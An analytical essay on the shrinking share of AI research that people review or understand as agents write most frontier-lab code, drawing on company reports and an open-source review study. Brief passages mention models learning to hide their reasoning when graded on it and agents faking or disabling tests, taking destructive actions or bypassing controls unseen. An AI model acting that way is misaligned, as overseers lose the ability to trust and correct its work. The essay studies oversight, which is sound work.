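# How much of AI research people still understand as AI does more of it

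## What it means for people to understand AI research

AI research and development is the work of building new AI systems and improving existing ones. Until early 2025, people at the leading AI companies wrote nearly all of the code for this work. AI systems now write most of it, and they run a growing share of the experiments and analysis. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code as of May 2026. Several researchers, including some at these companies, think that people therefore understand a shrinking share of the work behind each new model. Whether they are right depends largely on what counts as work and as understanding.

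### How people and agents build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, a very large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. To make one, a company's staff collect and filter data, write the software that trains the network, and test possible improvements in small experiments. They use the improvements that work in a large training run, which sets the weights. Evaluations then measure what the model can do and how it behaves. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt at a full job description for this work, divides the work into over sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the phases as deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running, analysing and communicating.

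An agent is an AI system that runs code and uses tools to work through a task by itself, with or without a person watching. At OpenAI, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January 2026. By August, their use for technical help and monitoring training runs had also grown notably. High-level planning remained a minimal part of their output, and people still set research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

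The tasks can be substantial. When a routine software upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave the company's model, Claude, access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, reported at a workshop in July 2025. An employee of a frontier company was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, which are practice tasks for a future model to learn from. He could not have made nearly that many alone, and it seems unlikely that he examined each one closely.

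Most code enters a company's shared codebase through a pull request. The author, whether a person or an agent, proposes a change, and the software shows which lines it would add and remove. A reviewer other than the author reads those lines, comments on them, and approves the change or sends it back. Anthropic now also has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Review catches mistakes, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes it as the traditional way people come to understand code that others wrote.

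### The claim, and three levels of legibility

The legible share of AI research is the fraction of its output that the people responsible for it have read, understand or could vouch for. The claim is that this share falls as AI systems do more of the research. Toner and colleagues similarly say that heavily automated research would likely produce fewer outputs that people can follow and leave less time for review, because competition pushes companies to move fast. They add that close human oversight would remain possible in principle.

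The claim is about the fraction of the research that people understand, so it can be true of a company whose staff read more than ever, if the company's research output grows even faster. "People" here means those responsible for the research, who directed it and accepted its results, rather than every employee.

In practice, someone may read a piece of work without understanding it, or understand it without being able to vouch for it. People understand the work if they can explain what it does, why it does it that way and how it might fail. They can vouch for it if they can say, with reasons they can defend, that it does what it should and nothing harmful.

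In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, code scores the attempt (called an episode), and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an agent proposes a forty-line change to the scoring code for a set of office tasks, so that a second model grades the finished documents, and the tests pass.

An engineer who goes through the forty lines and approves them has read the change. She understands it if she can explain what the code sends to the grader and what happens when a document is missing. She might then notice that it sends the whole transcript, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before or while it acts. To vouch for the change, she needs information that isn't in the forty lines. She has to know that the company wants to keep chains of thought out of the scoring, because a model rewarded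 for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. She also needs evidence that none reaches the grader, for instance from checking what the grader received.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had checked its training environments beforehand and found numerous faults, but some problematic environments still got through. The company therefore trained several models on code that nobody could vouch for. This isn't evidence that AI writes worse code than people do,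 since a person may well have made the error.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that reading just 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received would likely have exposed the error, provided the reader knew that chains of thought should not be there. The arithmetic supports this, because if 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include no faulty episode is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). A sample this small would probably miss a much rarer fault. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 random samples would have had less than a 1% chance of including an affected one.

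Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also guesses that this happened because many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was directly responsible for making sure that every environment kept the reasoning hidden. If so, each environment may still have had someone who had read and even understood its code. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* recounts that OpenAI made the same kind of mistake in some of its training and found it with a system that scans past runs for exposed reasoning. So careful reading is not always enough for people to vouch for work, and sampling or a good tool can sometimes let them vouch for work they have mostly not read.

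Bodkin and colleagues propose examining researchers on their own projects. They would require a thorough grasp of a project's design, process and code behaviour, but only good familiarity with its findings. This standard would apply to the team as a whole, so each key aspect would need at least one responsible person who can answer questions about it.

Measures of automation do not track any of these levels of understanding. Epoch AI rates tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of the task and the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do that without understanding the outputs. They also call approval without comprehension meaningless, which seems too strong, because an approver who cannot explain the code may still have tested its results.

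### What the share is a share of

The simplest way to calculate the share is to divide the lines of code that people read by the lines produced. If a team reads 1,000 lines a day, and the team and its tools produce 1,250, it reads 80% of them. If output rises to 10,000 lines a day, the share falls to 10%, though the team reads as much as before. The number of unread lines grows from 250 a day to 9,000. To get back to 80%, the team would have to read 8,000 lines a day.

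Lines are one possible unit. The table shows the same imaginary team over a five-day week at the higher pace, with invented figures for the other units. Language models process and generate text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word.

| Unit | Total for the week | What people covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written by agents | 500 million | 500,000 read | 0.1% |
| Lines of merged code | 50,000 | 5,000 read | 10% |
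| Contributions | 10 | 7 understood | 70% |
| Decisions on what to pursue or release | 20 | 19 understood | 95% |

This week could accurately support either a pessimistic or an optimistic view, depending on what is counted. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) counts tokens and projects that by 2030 even 1,000 full-time researchers could read less than a millionth of what automated researchers write. But those tokens include abandoned attempts and passing thoughts, most of which nobody would need to see. Lines of code are closer to the product, but Anthropic itself calls them an imperfect measure because they capture quantity over quality. A line that decides what a model gets rewarded for counts the same as a line of formatting.

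Bodkin and colleagues prefer the contribution, which they define as a meaningful unit of work that has an accountable person or team and changes the organisation's products or beliefs. Examples include a completed experiment with its conclusion and a new dataset in the training mix. A contribution can be any size, and a single one may include many pull requests with hundreds of commits (individual saved changes to the code) in total, or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. This seems the most useful unit for asking whether anyone could vouch for the work, though someone has to judge where one contribution ends and the next begins.

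The share of AI research that people understand looks highest when it is measured by large decisions alone. OpenAI says that people set priorities and decide on deployment, which implies a share near 100% at that level. But agents also make many small choices, such as which data to drop or which odd result to ignore, and some of these turn out to matter.

The choice of unit changes the answer for real data too. Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI in the open. Among ordinary contributors' requests with no detectable AI use, the share reviewed by at least one other person stayed at roughly 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026, but human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate. Comments are a rough proxy for attention, since a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add.

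### Oversight and the oversight gap

When people understand only a small share of AI research, this matters only if they needed to understand the rest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. A company with enough experts and good monitoring tools can still have a gap if it skips oversight to save time or money.

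The gap can shrink even as the share of the research that people understand falls. If agents make fewer errors than people, each piece of work needs less checking. Agents also leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. But agents also produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour, all of which may need review. Researchers who stop doing the hands-on work may also lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot a mistake, and the organisation comes to depend on work that nobody in it understands, which some call comprehension debt.

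Chan and colleagues compare the hopeful case to the history of programming. Programmers once wrote in assembly, a notation close to the machine's own instructions. Today they write in higher-level languages, and a compiler translates their code into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. The share of machine instructions that people understand fell sharply decades ago, but few people mind. Programs are more complex than before and still behave roughly as intended.

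This is a fair warning against treating a low share as bad in itself, but it is less reassuring about agents. A compiler follows a fixed specification and rarely has bugs. An agent asked to make a grader more accurate has to make most of the choices itself. That leaves room for errors like the one in Anthropic's reward code, which went unnoticed through the training of several models.

### Opaque models and illegible research

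Understanding AI research is different from understanding what happens inside a trained neural network. People have never fully understood the networks, even when they wrote all the training code by hand. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that AI is "grown more than designed": training repeats a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, producing a system too complex to describe fully. Pachocki likens studying such a system to neuroscience, in which researchers find small mechanisms but cannot explain the whole.

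People could understand how they had made the network, including which data went in, what the reward code scored, and why one experiment led to the next. The claim that people understand a falling share of AI research is about this knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues make the same distinction, and do not expect researchers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field as a whole knows. Still, each kind of ignorance makes the other worse, because the less people can learn from the finished network, the more they have to rely on knowing how it was made to judge whether it is aligned.

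This worry is about ten years old. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described scalable oversight as the problem of making good use of limited human supervision when training AI. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that, across science, AI may work in concepts foreign to us, or its discoveries may be buried in more output than any institution can make sense of. For AI research, Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code anymore, and that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models drive.

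## How much AI produces and how much people still review

AI companies publish a good deal about how much their agents produce, but little about how much of it their staff review. The best evidence on review comes from open-source projects. Any estimate of the share that people review at a frontier company therefore has to combine company data on output with open-source data on review.

### How much code AI writes

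Executives at the largest developers give similar figures. Sundar Pichai said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of new code at Google and that engineers approve it, and Greg Brockman put the figure at 80% for OpenAI, as Bodkin and colleagues note. At Anthropic, the share was in the low single digits until the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. It was over 80% in May 2026. By September it was over 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae (2026) covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The increase from May to September may be smaller than these figures suggest, since The Decoder's headline about the May figure already used "over 90%".

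These shares give little idea of how much code there is to review. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the filing, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. If an engineer still typed as much code by hand as in 2024, AI would have written 87.5% of the code at the first pace and almost 98% at the second. AI's share would have risen by about ten percentage points while the volume of code grew more than fivefold.

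It is unclear whether the 8-fold and 45-fold figures measure the same thing. Both compare code per engineer per day with 2024. If they are comparable, output per engineer grew 5.6 times in a single quarter, after taking about six quarters to grow 8 times. But Anthropic describes the 8-fold figure as the output of the "typical" engineer in one place and as an average in another, and the two can differ a lot when a few people run very large numbers of agents. Use is uneven at OpenAI, where the median researcher used a little over $600 of model time a day in mid-August and the 90th percentile user more than $7,000. A few very large rewrites of existing code could also push up an average.

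Anthropic's report uses two different baselines for the figure of 8. Its introduction compares current output with 2021–2025, while its body compares it with 2024. The difference matters because output was already climbing in 2025. The 8 still seems the safer figure to use. The figure of 45 suggests that output kept growing steeply, but the two figures don't give a reliable growth rate.

Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The company suspects that the real gain was somewhat lower. The pace of model improvement has increased even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*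 (2026) puts it at about twice the earlier pace.

The number of lines matters more for review than the productivity gain does, because a careful reviewer has to read every line whether or not it advances the research. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. It was probably worth doing, but it also gave the company over 800 more changes to understand.

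### Agent labour and the tasks agents lead

OpenAI compares how long its agents run with how long its people work. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked, so the ratio at least tripled in under three months. The figure covers most but not all use of coding agents, and the research organisation includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

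An hour of an agent's time is hard to compare with an hour of a person's, because the agent may spend it waiting for a test to finish or may write far more than a person could. Still, the ratio means that the average researcher could not watch all of this work as it happens, at least not one agent at a time. More researchers are also running four or more agents at once.

The people at OpenAI who run experiments each ran more of them in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with heavier use of its agents, but also that its computing power had grown significantly. More computing power would have allowed more experiments anyway. Each experiment needs someone to interpret it, so the number of experiments may matter as much for human understanding as the amount of code does.

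Anthropic uses a different measure of labour, the number of agents running at once. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that about 30,000 were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If that held around the clock, they would have done the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day. To match OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, Anthropic would need about 29,000 researchers and engineers at work each day, far more than it has. Either Anthropic relies on agents much more heavily or the two companies count running agents differently. Different counting seems likely to explain at least part of the gap, so these numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

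Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. AI leads a task when it does most of the work under human supervision, which is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

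Anthropic's own models did the rating. They can rate far more work than people could, but a model may overestimate or underestimate how much a person contributed outside the records it is given, for example in a conversation with a colleague.

### How often people step in

The companies' closest measure of human attention is the number of interventions, or times a person corrects or redirects an agent. From January to July 2026, over half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

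This is decent evidence that people were still following many of the longer tasks. It also means that agents finished a sizeable minority of them without any correction, though each would have taken a person half a day or more. OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether anyone read the results afterwards.

The rate at which Anthropic staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year, even on the most complex tasks. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude writes code that works, and better models are probably the main reason. But the rate of corrections would also fall if people watched less closely. The success rate could mislead too, because a Claude model judges whether each session clearly succeeded without needing corrections, and it could miss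 a subtle error that the user also missed.

Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest thing to a published measure of understanding, but they point out that a person can intervene without understanding the code. Telling the agent to try again after seeing an error message counts as an intervention, and so does spotting a flaw in the design of an experiment.

People at OpenAI also ask each other for technical help less often. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have declined, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. Researchers may well get faster and better answers from agents, but a researcher who asks an agent instead of a colleague may be the only person who knows about the problem.

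### What the open-source study measured

The largest study so far to provide direct evidence on review is by Bodkin and colleagues. It uses public records from GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. The sample has 2,135 repositories, each of which holds a project's code and its history. Of these, 1,278 belong to 179 organisations that mainly develop AI, and the other 857 are AI projects at 45 broader organisations.

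The study compares three quarters, from October 2025 to June 2026, with a control quarter at the start of 2024, before the agents it can detect were in use. Merged pull requests rose from about 54,000 in the control quarter to about 162,000 in the last quarter, partly because the number of repositories with enough activity to count rose from 465 to 1,152. To treat old and new requests alike, Bodkin and colleagues counted only the reviews, comments and merges that happened within eight weeks of each request. In the two quarters they checked, more than 97% of all such activity fell within that limit.

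Agents can leave traces in the code changes they submit, such as a note saying that Claude Code generated the change, a bot account as author, or a typical name for the working copy of the code. By these signs, AI contributed to 3% of the submitted requests in late 2025 and 17% by the second quarter of 2026. The true share must be higher, because some tools, including OpenAI's Codex command-line program, leave no such trace by default, and neither does a person who copies code from a chatbot. The control quarter also included undetected AI use, since programmers already used chatbots and automatic code completion in early 2024.

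Bodkin and colleagues also separated out 42 "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. These accounts use automation to submit requests in bulk, but the researchers did not check how much of that automation was AI.

### Most changes still get a reviewer

Adding up the study's monthly counts shows how many of the merged requests in its review analysis got a formal review from another person.

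| Type of pull request | Merged, early 2024 | Reviewed | Merged, April–June 2026 | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 48,039 | 77% | 99,117 | 78% |
| AI detected | 0 | – | 23,935 | 70% |
| High-volume accounts | 2,367 | 49% | 21,992 | 22% |
| All | 50,406 | 76% | 145,044 | 69% |

The overall share fell by only about seven percentage points, and nearly all of the drop came from the high-volume accounts. Without them, the share went from 77.4% to 76.9%. The number of merged requests that nobody else reviewed rose from about 12,000 to about 45,500 a quarter, partly because the set of projects was larger.

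Changes with detected AI use got a review less often than other changes in every month of the study period, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. With that weighting, the average review rates for the two groups in June 2026 were 78.1% and 78.2%.

For example, suppose one project has twenty contributors and reviews 80 of its 100 AI-written changes, while another has two contributors and reviews 50 of its 100. Across both projects, 65% of the changes get a review, but the average is 77% if each project's review rate is weighted by its number of contributors. The actual gap seems to come from projects where relatively few people merge many AI-written changes. A typical developer's team reviews AI-written code about as often as other code. But the lower figure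 is the relevant one for how much of the code someone has reviewed, because the total includes those projects' changes too.

The high-volume accounts had the lowest review rate, which fell to 20% by June 2026. Their share of merged requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2% over the period. The review rate fell less, to about 40%, among repositories active in all four quarters, so newer or less regular projects explain much of the drop. Many of these requests may be routine, such as automatic updates to the version of a software library, and people may not need to read most of them. The study did not classify the requests by content, so it is hard to know how worrying the decline in review is.

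### Reviewers write fewer comments per line

The rate of comments changed much more than the rate of review. Bodkin and colleagues counted the comments human reviewers left on specific lines of code in merged requests that had received a human review. In early 2024, reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 for changes with no detected AI use and 1.44 for changes with detected AI use, or 46% and 36% of the earlier level. In the 332 repositories active throughout the period, the corresponding figures were 52% and 36%.

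In the study's counts, the average reviewed request with no detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while the average number of comments on it fell from 1.45 to 1.10. About two thirds of the decline (in logarithmic terms) therefore came from longer requests, and one third from fewer comments on each.

In June 2026, the average AI-assisted request had about 770 changed lines and received 1.11 comments, almost exactly as many comments as other requests. AI-assisted requests were longer, so they received fewer comments per line, but reviewers do not seem to have commented less because an AI wrote the changes.

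Coding agents are probably not the only cause of the decline. The rate for changes without detected AI use had already dropped to 72% of its earlier level by October 2025, when only a few percent of requests showed traces of AI. Undetected AI use may explain some of this drop. The projects may also have changed their habits or moved more of their discussion into meetings and chat.

### A fixed amount of attention

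Bodkin and colleagues followed 337 regular contributors who submitted pull requests in all four quarters. The median contributor submitted about 6,300 changed lines in early 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, 2.83 times as many. Contributors with detected AI use reached 3.02 times their earlier level, and those without it reached 2.32 times. That is a surprisingly large increase for people writing by hand, which again suggests that some of them used AI undetected.

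At the 2024 rate of comments, 6,300 lines would have received about 25 comments in a quarter. At the June 2026 rates, the 17,700 lines would receive about 32 if the changes had no detected AI use, or 26 if they were AI-assisted. By these estimates, the total number of comments on a contributor's work grew little, although the amount of code nearly tripled.

| Group of contributors | Growth in code | Comments per line, relative to 2024 | Total comments, relative to 2024 |
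|---|---|---|---|
| All, at the rate without detected AI use | 2.83 | 0.46 | 1.30 |
| With detected AI use | 3.02 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Without detected AI use | 2.32 | 0.46 | 1.07 |

This calculation mixes two kinds of statistics. The growth in code is a median over people who stayed active for more than two years, while the comment rates pool all the changes in the sample, so large projects dominate them. The growth figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.10 to 3.64. Across that interval, total comments in the first row of the table would range from about the same as in 2024 to two thirds higher.

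A second calculation uses totals instead of medians. Outside the high-volume accounts, reviewers wrote roughly 54,000 comments on particular lines in early 2024 and 108,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Meanwhile, the number of active authors who belonged to one of the projects grew from 1,432 to 3,526. Comments per such author therefore fell by about a fifth, from about 38 to 31, while the volume of reviewed code grew more than fourfold. Authors are only a stand-in for reviewers here, and the mix of projects changed, but the two calculations err in different ways and both show fairly little change.

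The simplest explanation is that reviewers have a roughly fixed amount of attention and now spread it over more code. A senior engineer who could spend an hour a day on review in 2024 probably still has about an hour. If more changes arrive and each is longer, the engineer can still approve them all by examining each line less closely. Because an approval takes little time, this would also explain why the review rate stayed steady while comments per line fell by more than half.

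Other explanations are less worrying. AI tools may write more words for the same function, so that a thousand lines contain fewer decisions. The study's line counts include generated files and copied libraries, which few people would read closely. Automated reviewers may also catch small errors first, leaving people with less to point out. If the code had become clearer, reviewers would have fewer questions.

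Evidence from Anthropic gives little support to the last of these explanations. Many staff there thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026, and code of equal quality should need about as many review comments per line as before. Each of the other explanations could account for some of the decline, but the data don't show how much is due to them and how much to reviewers giving each line less attention.

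Unlike frontier companies, open-source projects depend on volunteers and outside contributors, some of whom may hide their use of AI because a project discourages it. A company can require review and pay people to do it, but it also has far more agents per person. Code per engineer had grown eightfold at Anthropic by the second quarter of 2026, compared with about threefold among the open-source contributors. If Anthropic's engineers also had a fixed amount of attention for review, each line would have received about an eighth as much attention as in 2024. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because Anthropic has published no equivalent of the comment rate.

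### What the companies say about who reviews what

The companies' statements suggest that they no longer expect people to read everything. Fiona Fung, an engineering leader at Anthropic, has described the rule as human review "where it matters". This is a sensible way to use scarce time, but it depends on knowing in advance which changes matter, and that can be hard to tell without examining them. Faults can also get into code that plainly matters, as happened with Anthropic's reward code.

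Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a guide called *Steps of AI Adoption* in July 2026 and placed Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4". According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, development at step 3 is automated, and people look at the work only when something seems to need their attention. The safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run at once. People set the overall intent and still step in only when needed. Neither step requires documentation that people can understand, or any check that somebody understands the result.

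This is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's own account of the rise in output, in which engineers direct and review the code instead of typing it. Both descriptions could be accurate for different teams, and Cherny's steps describe ways of working, not a binding policy. Anthropic predicts that people will stop writing code entirely once AI-written code is as good as theirs, and that human review will then slow AI development if people can't keep up with what Claude generates.

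The evidence on how much AI output people at OpenAI still read is more anecdotal. A researcher there who posts as roon wrote in 2026 that staff have little choice but to ask another copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what the first copy produced, and estimated that people were still reading the code 1 to 1.5 model generations earlier. This impression agrees with what Daniel Selsam wrote about his own work.

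### No company publishes a measure of understanding

Anthropic measures how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. OpenAI reports on code, experiments, agent use, success and interventions. Bodkin and colleagues found that no frontier company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what the agents produce. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how high or low any of its published figures would have to be for it to slow down or add human review.

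Some indirect measures would be fairly easy to collect. The companies already analyse logs of staff sessions with agents to measure productivity. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using the same logs to see how often and for how long people inspect an agent's output, how precisely they specify what they want, and whether they ask the agent to explain or justify its work. A company could also check how accurately its documentation describes the code.

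None of these measures would prove that anyone understands the work. A person can keep a file open for an hour without following it, and an expert may need only a minute. Nobody has yet tested whether such measures predict how well people can explain their own projects. That would require examining people directly, as comprehension audits would. Still, it would be useful to know if the time people spend inspecting agents' work fell sharply, and at present the public would not find out.

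## The argument from reading capacity

A company employs a limited number of people, who read at a limited speed, but it can run more agents whenever it gets more chips. Lermen argues that automated AI research will therefore produce far more than people can oversee by reading. The argument depends on the oversight ratio, which is the amount of AI output divided by the amount the available people could read in the same time. When the ratio is above 1, some of the output goes unread.

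### Lermen's estimate

Lermen imagines a company that runs 10,000 agents, each generating 1,000 tokens a second. Together, the agents produce 864 billion tokens a day. The company also has 1,000 researchers who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Together, the researchers read 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day. If a token counts as a word, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read.

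Multiplying two simpler ratios, 42 and 240, gives the same result of 10,080. The agents work around the clock, for a total of 1.68 million hours a week compared with the researchers' 40,000, so there are 42 agent hours for every human hour. An agent also writes 60,000 tokens a minute, 240 times as many as a person reads in the same time.

Lermen then assumes that the number of agents grows about 3.3 times a year, in step with the world's computing capacity for AI. Over four years this multiplies the output by 3.3^4, or about 119, while the number of readers stays at 1,000. By September 2030 the ratio would be about 1.2 million.

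That growth rate may be too high. Epoch AI now finds that the amount of new capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate, the ratio would reach about 390,000 in four years. But the leading companies may keep up the faster pace, because Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

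Use of agents can also grow faster than the supply of chips for a while. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI showing the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from about $50 in April 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Some of that increase may come from a more expensive model, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the later GPT-6 Astra.

### The assumptions that matter most

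Several of Lermen's assumptions make the ratio too low. Nobody reads for 40 hours a week, and code takes longer to follow than ordinary prose. Lermen also leaves out efficiency gains that would let the same chips run more agents. The figure of 10,000 agents also looks low now, since Anthropic's main internal platform had about 30,000 running at once in August 2026.

The estimate is probably too high because it assumes a speed of 1,000 tokens a second. That figure comes from a demonstration by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which presented it as breaking a barrier. Agents also spend much of their time waiting for tests and experiments to finish. Lermen replies that other agents would use the idle chips. This is reasonable, but it means that the 10,000 includes only agents writing at a given moment, so the company would need more than 10,000 in total.

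OpenAI's spending figures allow a rough check of Lermen's ratio of 10,000. His assumptions imply that agents generate 864 million tokens per researcher per day. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the median researcher's $600 a day would buy at most 60 million, which gives a ratio of about 700. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, who spends over $7,000 a day, the ratio could reach about 8,000. The true ratios would be lower at that price, because part of the money pays for text that the agents read. So 10,000 seems too high for a typical researcher at OpenAI today, though perhaps not by much for the heaviest users.

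### Counting finished work instead

Most of these tokens are intermediate work, and people don't see a human colleague's every thought either. *Tokenomics* (2026) measured how agents use tokens in software tasks and found that nearly half of the generated text was reasoning.

More text often doesn't mean more to understand. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. The most expensive run on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, while agents in the expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

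*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they made only about 10% more commits. If the same relation held over Lermen's four years, 119 times as many tokens would less than double the number of commits. The relation probably won't hold for that long, because better models will change how people work, but it suggests that tokens are a poor measure of how much there is to understand.

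A company's total token use also greatly overstates how much new text there is, because an agent resends its accumulated context at every step. At JetBrains, the median request sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as the model returned. Lermen avoids this mistake by counting only what agents generate.

Merged code is closer to a finished product. Frontier companies don't publish how many lines each engineer merges, but the median open-source contributor in the study by Bodkin and colleagues submitted about 6,300 changed lines in early 2024. If an engineer at Anthropic merged that much per quarter in 2024, and careful reading covers 150 lines an hour, reading it all would have taken 42 hours, or 8% of a quarter's working time. At 8 times as much code, the company's figure for the second quarter of 2026, it would take 336 hours, or 65%. At 45 times, the third-quarter figure, it would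 take 1,890 hours, or 3.6 times the engineer's working time.

Researchers could keep up with experiment reports more easily. If a researcher had 30 experiments a week, each with a 2,000-word report, reading all the reports at Lermen's speed would take a tenth of the week. There are fewer major decisions than experiments.

Replacing Lermen's figure of 42 agent workdays per human workday with OpenAI's measured 3.1 would also lower the estimate, bringing the token ratio down to about 740. The ratio would fall further, to 37, if agents averaged 50 tokens a second including waiting time.

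| What people would have to read or watch | Oversight ratio |
|---|---|
| All generated tokens, on Lermen's assumptions | 10,000 |
| All generated tokens, with OpenAI's labour ratio | 740 |
| The same, at 50 tokens a second | 37 |
| Merged code, at 45 times the 2024 level | 3.6 |
| Agents at work, watched live | 3.1 |
| Merged code, at 8 times the 2024 level | 0.65 |
| Thirty experiment reports a week | 0.1 |

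These figures are rough, and several depend on invented inputs. Still, the ratio falls by a factor of 100,000 from the top of the table to the bottom, so the choice of unit affects the result far more than whether computing capacity grows 2.5 or 3.3 times a year.

The lower rows leave out some work that matters. In a JetBrains survey of its staff, technical employees used coding agents for something other than writing code in 89% of the cases they described, most often to analyse data or brainstorm. This work may never appear in a merged change, but it can alter what a team believes and tries next.

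The comparison with human colleagues is also limited, because a colleague understands the work and can answer questions about it, even if nobody reads their every thought. When an agent does the work and nobody reads it, there may be no person who understands it and can answer questions about it.

### What people need to read

Much of AI research consists of running existing experiments with different settings, as Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark notes in *Automating AI Research*. Suppose that an agent tests 200 versions of one training setting. A researcher can understand the result from the design, the shared code and a chart, without opening 200 logs, but she needs to know how many versions the agent tested. If none of them helps and each has a 5% chance of looking helpful by luck, about ten will look helpful, and a report on only the best one would mislead her.

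She can also skip most discarded attempts if she only wants to know whether the final product works. These attempts matter more for judging the agent. Bodkin and colleagues write that inattentive researchers may miss problems such as faked tests, destructive actions and bypassed system controls. For example, an agent might disable a test, fail anyway, and then find a proper fix, leaving no trace of the first attempt in the merged code.

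Routine code seems the easiest to leave unread. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers mostly give agents simple, repetitive work, such as documentation, tests and updates to software libraries. Leading AI companies now give their agents much harder tasks, so the finding may not apply to them. Tests can also be important, because a bad test can let many faulty changes through.

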